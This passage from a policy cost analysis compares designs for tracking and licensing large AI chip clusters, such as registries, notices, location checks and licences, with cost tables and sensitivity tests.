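The objection to public notices would also apply to a transfer registry that published pending sales, since it would give foreign chip-makers the same advantage. Most of that risk would disappear if the government kept the entries confidential or sellers reported only after delivery. The objection to first refusal does not apply to registries, because recording a sale does not let anyone else take the chips.

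Brookings also argues that electricity has become a tighter limit on American AI than chips. It cites Microsoft's chief financial officer, who said in October 2025 that the company had been short of space or power, not processors. Where power is still the tighter limit, a licence review that ran during the wait for power would not slow building.

### Could better records allow freer exports?

Cheng also expects registration alone to do little harm to Western competitiveness. This conclusion is based on reasoning about the design rather than measurements from a working scheme, but A's tiny filing cost is consistent with it.

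Records might help exporters. A government that can see where chips go has less reason to refuse a sale. The AI Diffusion Rule accepted information in place of a licence for small orders, and the November rule does the same for American companies in the five added countries. The savings could be large. For B, a year of timed location signals would pay for itself if it shortened one licence review by a little over two hours.

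So far the US has let only some companies avoid the licence by filing reports. Under the November rule, the exemption depends on where a company has its headquarters, so a Malaysian cloud firm that files the same reports as an American competitor still needs a licence. The argument for trusted records would be much stronger if foreign companies could earn the exemption too.

Buyers may also dislike the tracking itself. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether the location checks in the Chip Security Act would preserve or erode foreign trust in American technology. Nvidia's decision to require its location tool at specialised cloud firms outside the US should provide some evidence. The worry would look exaggerated if those firms kept buying Nvidia chips at the same rate, but if many switched to suppliers with no such requirement, analysts would have the first real measurement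 of sales lost to tracking. Firms could also switch because of the new export licences, so the best evidence would come from countries that the November rule did not add to its list.

### Acting alone or with other countries

A scheme that slows the building of clusters does less harm to a country's competitiveness if rivals adopt it too. If the United States alone introduced a licence that delayed every cluster by 30 days, its developers would lose 30 days relative to all foreign competitors. If its main partners introduced the same delay, American developers would lose no time relative to developers in those countries, but would still lose 30 days relative to those in China. Joint adoption also gives companies less reason to relocate, because a company could not avoid the licence by moving from Texas to Canada.

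Filing costs, by contrast, depend largely on whether countries use the same form. If A had clusters in four countries, each with its own form taking 333 hours, it would spend about $133,000 a year on filing. If the countries agreed on one form and each additional country needed only 20 extra hours, the cost would fall to about $39,000. Countries that adopted the same goals but used different forms would make companies pay several times to report much the same information.

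To win cooperation, the United States offered exemptions from its December 2024 export controls to countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that adopted matching rules, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. A registry could work similarly, with chips moving freely between countries that kept comparable records. Partners would then have a reason to join and a say in what the records contained. This would take time, because several governments would have to agree on a threshold, a form and rules for sharing secrets. A country that wanted records quickly could begin alone with a notice, which would cost less than a licence, and add the licence when others were ready.

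China's own controls also affect the comparison. In November 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Beijing had told data centres receiving state money to use only Chinese AI chips. Any sales that American companies lose because of such an order belong in the baseline, since a US registry would neither cause nor prevent them. Chinese developers already face limits from both governments on which chips they can use, so it would be wrong to compare a regulated American developer with a Chinese one that can buy any chip it likes.

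An American delay would still do harm despite these limits. If US developers were six months ahead, a 30-day licensing delay would use up about a sixth of the lead, whatever rules applied in China, while a requirement only to give notice would use up none of it. China's controls also fall short of joint adoption, because they favour Chinese suppliers and give other governments no record of where the chips are. China could count as a partner in a registry only if foreign inspectors could check its entries. Their visits would cost little, but Beijing would have to let them in, and would surely ask to send its own inspectors to American data centres.

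## Comparing the designs on the same assumptions

A fair comparison applies all six designs to the same industry in the same year. Suppose 15 firms own large clusters, which is the highest number in the range that BIS gave in the Federal Register (2024). Each firm opens one new cluster the size of operator A's that year, so together they would install 1.5 million chips worth $60 billion. Staff time costs $100 an hour, and each covered firm spends 333 hours a year on filing. A licence takes 30 days, during which the finished cluster stands idle.

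In the table, O marks a figure that a government published. D marks one derived from a published figure, and A marks one that depends mainly on an assumption. The low, medium and high ratings are judgements.

| Design | Firms covered | Filing, per year | Agency, per year | Delay, per year | Information exposed | Effect on small firms | Effect on competitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
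| Vendor sales records | 3 (D) | $0.1 million (A) | $0.2 million (A) | None | Low | Low | Low |
| Cluster notice | 15 (O) | $0.5 million (D) | $1 million (A) | None | Medium | Low | Low |
| Transfer registry | 50 (A) | $1.7 million (A) | $1.2 million (A) | None | High | Medium | Low |
| Registry with location checks | 50 (A) | $1.8 million (A) | $2.4 million (O) | None | High | Medium | Medium |
| Cluster licence | 15 (O) | $0.5 million (D) | $2.3 million (A) | $1,480 million (A) | High | Medium | High |
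| On-chip licence | 15 (O) | $0.5 million (D) | $4.8 million (A) | $736 million in hardware and lost speed (A) | Medium | High | High |

Most of the agency figures use the $240,000 that CBO allows for each official. Vendor records get one official, notices get two officials and a $500,000 secure portal, and the transfer registry gets five officials. Location checks get ten, which is CBO's number for the Chip Security Act. On-chip licences get 20 because someone has to keep the key service running day and night. Each cluster licence application takes half a year of work by an expert who costs $308,000 a year.

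The location checks here consist of one audit a year at each large cluster. The on-chip figure assumes that the guarantee hardware costs 5 percent of the chip price, spread over four years, and slows the chip by 1 percent. It includes only the costs to the 15 large owners, but a chip designer would probably put the hardware in every chip it sold, so C would pay for it too.

Vendor records would cost about $0.3 million a year in total, cluster notices $1.5 million, the transfer registry $2.9 million and location checks $4.2 million. On-chip licences would cost $741 million and cluster licences nearly $1.5 billion.

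The cost ranking of the four cheapest designs is not very reliable. If sellers had to report each eight-chip server separately, the transfer registry would cost $9.4 million more and become the most expensive of the four. If each of the 15 firms had a 1 percent chance of losing the secrecy of its expansion plans, the cluster notice would cost $3 million more and become more expensive than two of the others. An on-chip licence that ran in firmware, with no extra hardware, might cost only $7 million, though a determined owner could tamper with it. But none of these changes brings any of the four close to the cost of a licence that leaves finished clusters idle.

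### Two designs worked through for A, B and C

Operators B and C would file nothing at the 2024 threshold. The next table shows what each would pay if the rule covered it, first for a yearly cluster notice and then for a cluster licence with a 30-day wait. The 333 hours are a high figure for a yearly form that covers only hardware. Setting up costs the same as one year's filing, and each operator spreads that cost over five years.

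| Yearly cost | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing, 333 hours | $33,300 | $33,300 | $33,300 |
| Share of set-up | $6,660 | $6,660 | $6,660 |
| Expected loss from a leak, at 1% | $200,000 | $4,000 | $130 |
| Total for a notice | $240,000 | $44,000 | $40,000 |
| Notice as a share of hardware value | 0.006% | 0.05% | 1.6% |
| Added cost of 30 idle days | $98.6 million | $2 million | $63,000 |
| Total for a licence | $98.9 million | $2 million | $103,000 |
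| Licence as a share of hardware value | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4% |

The licence costs about 400 times as much as the notice for A, but only about two and a half times as much for C, because C's hardware loses little value in a month while its paperwork is as long as A's. A 20-hour form would cut the cost of C's notice to about $2,500 and that of its licence to about $66,000. The same form would save A about $38,000, which is less than A loses in 20 minutes of waiting.

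A licence costs A and B the same share of what they own, because the cost of idle time is proportional to what each owns. The burden is therefore more even under a licence than under a notice, but only because a licence is expensive for everyone.

The licence total applies to a year in which the operator opens a cluster. If A opened one cluster every four years and otherwise only filed updates, its licence costs would average about $25 million a year.

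### Changing one assumption at a time

The table gives the yearly total for each design in millions of dollars, including the agency's costs.

| Assumption changed | Vendor records | Cluster notice | Transfer registry | Location checks | On-chip licence | Cluster licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 741 | 1,482 |
| Ten times the hours | 1.2 | 6 | 18 | 19 | 746 | 1,487 |
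| Threshold 100 times lower | 0.3 | 52 | 60 | 87 | 2,190 | 4,474 |
| 90-day wait | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 741 | 4,441 |
| Review during construction | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 741 | 2.8 |

Multiplying the filing hours by ten doesn't change how the designs rank by cost. The filing bill for a notice rises from $0.5 million to $5 million, which is still less than a three-hour wait would cost the 15 firms combined. Even if industry is right about the hours, a notice would still cost less than a licence.

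A threshold 100 times lower would be 10^18 OP/s, or about 1,010 H100s at 16 bits. B would be above it and C below it. Scher and Thiergart treat one megawatt as roughly 1,000 H100s, so the 1,400 US data centres the Energy Information Administration expects to survey give a rough upper limit on the number of owners. Many of those sites do no AI work. The calculation assumes that every added owner resembles B and opens a cluster that year, and that the agency needs ten times as many staff to keep its records.

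The order again stays the same, but the length of the form matters more to the government. Cutting the filing time from 333 hours per owner to 20 would reduce the cost of filing for the notice from $47 million to $2.8 million. Among location checks, timed signals at $3.10 a chip would become slightly cheaper than audits ($13 million against $15 million), because inspectors would have to visit so many small sites. A licensing office with staff for 15 reviews a year would need 93 years to review 1,400 applications.

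A 90-day wait triples the loss from idle clusters, and the cluster licence remains the most expensive design. The licence would cost less than guarantee hardware if reviews took less than about 15 days, but it would match the cost of a registry with yearly audits only if the wait for each finished cluster were about 40 minutes.

Reviewing applications during construction is the only change of the four that alters the ranking. The cluster licence moves from last place to about level with the transfer registry, and A's own cost drops from $98.9 million to roughly that of a notice. So the official length of the review matters less than when a firm may apply and whether it may keep building during the review. This result depends on the agency keeping to its timetable. If one of the 15 reviews ran 30 days past the opening date, the firm would lose 35 times the yearly cost of the whole scheme.

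### How proposers rate their own designs

People who propose these schemes mostly rate how soon they could work and seldom what they would cost.

| Measure | Scher and Thiergart | Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections of data centres | High feasibility, under 1 year | Currently deployable |
| Chip registry | High, under 1 year | Near-term |
| Timed network signals | High, 2 to 4 years | Near-term, if software alone is enough |
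| On-chip licence | Medium, 1 to 3 years in firmware or 2 to 5 with guarantee hardware | Requires research and development |

Scher and Thiergart base their ratings on published work and conversations with experts. "High" means that they know of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" means that fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year. In their time estimates, which cover both design and introduction, they assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call these assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the ratings.

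A peacetime registry would lack that urgency. The June text of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department a year just to issue its requirements, so "under a year" is a poor forecast for an ordinary regulation. The figure is still good evidence that a registry needs no new technology.

Ansari adapted a scale that engineers use to rate how ready a technology is. "Near-term" means that a measure needs engineering work but no basic research. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. The ratings are one person's reading of the literature, and Ansari says the paper does not address economic costs. Both sets of ratings draw on earlier work by Onni Aarne and colleagues for the on-chip measures, so their evidence overlaps.

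Ansari cites one cost estimate, from Brass and Aarne, that setting up and maintaining a software location check with several dozen servers around the world would cost under $1 million over several years. The figure of $3.10 a chip for timed signals assumes a service that costs $5 million a year to run. If $1 million covered four years and two million chips shared the service, the yearly cost would be about 73 cents a chip, most of it for investigating false alarms. Brass and Aarne's estimate may leave out the customer support and testing that a chip designer would need across several product lines, but either way the check would cost a tiny fraction of the chip's price.

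Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect the cost of managing a registry to be small and conclude that its threshold could be fairly low. A low threshold would make it easier to extend oversight later if smaller clusters turned out to be dangerous. They give no figure or calculation for the cost. A small cost is plausible for the agency, whose costs for a notice stay near $5 million even with 1,400 owners. But those owners would spend another $47 million on filing if the government used the long questionnaire, so the conclusion about the threshold holds only with a short form.

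Belfield argues that compliance would cost a small fraction of what it costs to develop a leading model, because a rule based on computing power applies only to firms with a great deal of money. A's figures support this for the cost of filing. But Belfield's scheme could eventually require approval before a large training run, and the argument leaves out the cost of waiting for it. Thirty idle days would cost A $99 million, which is also a small fraction, at 2.5 percent of its hardware's value, but few companies would consider it a minor expense.

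### Combining designs

A government could adopt more than one of the designs in the table. Vendor records and cluster notices above a high threshold would together cost about $1.8 million a year. Vendors would report chips sold to buyers of every size, including B and C, which would file nothing themselves. The notices would cover large owners that design their own chips and so never appear in a vendor's sales. The agency could also check the two records against each other. If a vendor reported selling A 100,000 chips and A declared 90,000, an official could ask about the other 10,000. Neither record would show a small owner's resale to another small owner.

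Belfield would introduce controls in stages, starting with a registry, then tracking each transfer with random audits, and only later putting controls on the chips themselves. Ansari also recommends beginning with measures that already work, and warns against passing laws that depend on technology nobody has built, since regulators could not enforce them. On cost alone, this order is sensible because the early stages are cheap and would still be useful if the later ones were never introduced.

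The export rule of November 2026, which Morrison Foerster describes, combines designs differently, requiring licences for some buyers and only reports for others. If a similar domestic scheme let 12 of the 15 firms file reports and required licences for the other three, the cost of delay would fall from $1.48 billion to $296 million. Those three would bear all of it, though, and if they were the newest firms, the scheme would protect their established rivals.

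Small owners could share a site as well as a form. Scher and Thiergart suggest tax incentives or other support for laboratories and start-ups that move their chips into large data centres but keep ownership of them. Visiting 100 laboratories like C once a year would cost about $900,000, or about $55,000 if they shared five buildings. The saving would have to cover the cost of the incentives and the moves. Some laboratories also need their machines close by.

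Scher and Thiergart also raise the possibility of registering data centres that hold no AI chips but could later house them. With a one-megawatt threshold, the list might include tens of thousands of sites worldwide. Officials estimate that the American energy survey costs $830 a site. At that rate, 10,000 sites would cost $8.3 million a year, and much of that money would be spent describing buildings that never hold an AI chip.

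### Adding a missing layer later

Delaying a transfer registry saves money if the government never needs the records. A four-year delay would save about $11.5 million if firms installed 1.5 million chips a year. By the end of the delay, there would be six million chips in 750,000 servers. If owners had resold 5 percent of the servers without telling anyone, and tracing each took ten hours, finding them would cost $37.5 million.

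On these numbers, delay saves money if owners resell fewer than about 1.5 percent of the servers, or if the chance of ever needing the records is below about 30 percent. All the inputs are guesses. The calculation also leaves out the servers that nobody could find however much they spent, which would matter a great deal to a government trying to enforce a halt.

Aarne and Petrie are fairly hopeful about a late start. They propose a census based on chip-makers' records and expect it to cover most chips easily, because a few multinational companies own them and export rules already require records. Scher and Thiergart are more cautious. They rate a registry as quick to set up but list tracking existing chips among the tasks that must begin early, noting that millions are already in use without any central record. The two views are compatible, since a late census would probably find A's chips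 within weeks but might never find a server that had passed through three small resellers.

Adding guarantee hardware late may be less expensive than replacing every chip. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could enclose existing chips in a tamper-proof box with a secure processor, after one to two years of development and another year of production and fitting. For A, the hardware would cost about $156 million at 5 percent of the chip price. If fitting it took each server out of use for two days, A would lose another $6.6 million. Replacing the chips would cost $3.1 billion. Nobody has shown that such a box can be fitted on this scale, and even this option would first require a record of where the chips are.

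### Checking a published estimate

A cost comparison has to start with the baseline. CBO's $214 million figure for the Chip Security Act leaves out export licence conditions, and a reader who missed that might conclude that location checks were nearly free. A comparison can also overstate a registry's cost by including inventory systems that cloud firms already run for billing.

Estimates of how many firms a threshold covers also go out of date quickly. BIS put the number at zero to 15 companies in September 2024, when its threshold for training runs was above all or virtually all models in use, according to the Federal Register. If the computing power behind leading models has kept doubling every six months, it has grown more than 20-fold since then. Many more than 15 firms may now be above the cluster threshold, and each extra firm would add $33,300 a year to the cost of a notice, or $99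 million to the cost of a licence with a 30-day wait.

A reader should also check whether the hours include due diligence, the work of gathering and verifying facts before filling in the form. The official estimate of 28.3 hours for the January 2026 chip rule, which PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* repeats, comes to 17 minutes for each extra application. No exporter could assemble the evidence listed in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* in that time. Collecting the buyer's customer-screening procedures alone could take several days of correspondence.

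Official estimates tend to leave out the costs of delay and refusal. The 5,000 hours for the 2024 proposal cover only paperwork, which is reasonable for a notice but would be badly misleading for a licence. CBO expects BIS to refuse more export licences under the Chip Security Act. It estimates the effect on fines and other penalties at less than $500,000 over ten years but gives no figure for the lost sales.

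Finally, it helps to know who wrote an estimate and what they wanted. The complaint about hours in CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) comes from a group whose members take in about a quarter of a trillion dollars a year, and some of them would probably have had to file. The comments also make the fair criticism that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have to review a great deal of information every quarter. Supporters of registries have an incentive to make the burden look small, and so does an agency estimating the burden of its own rule. The agency that issues a rule may also not be the one that wrote it. BIS announced the November 2026 remote-access rule as its own, but the announcement says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it.
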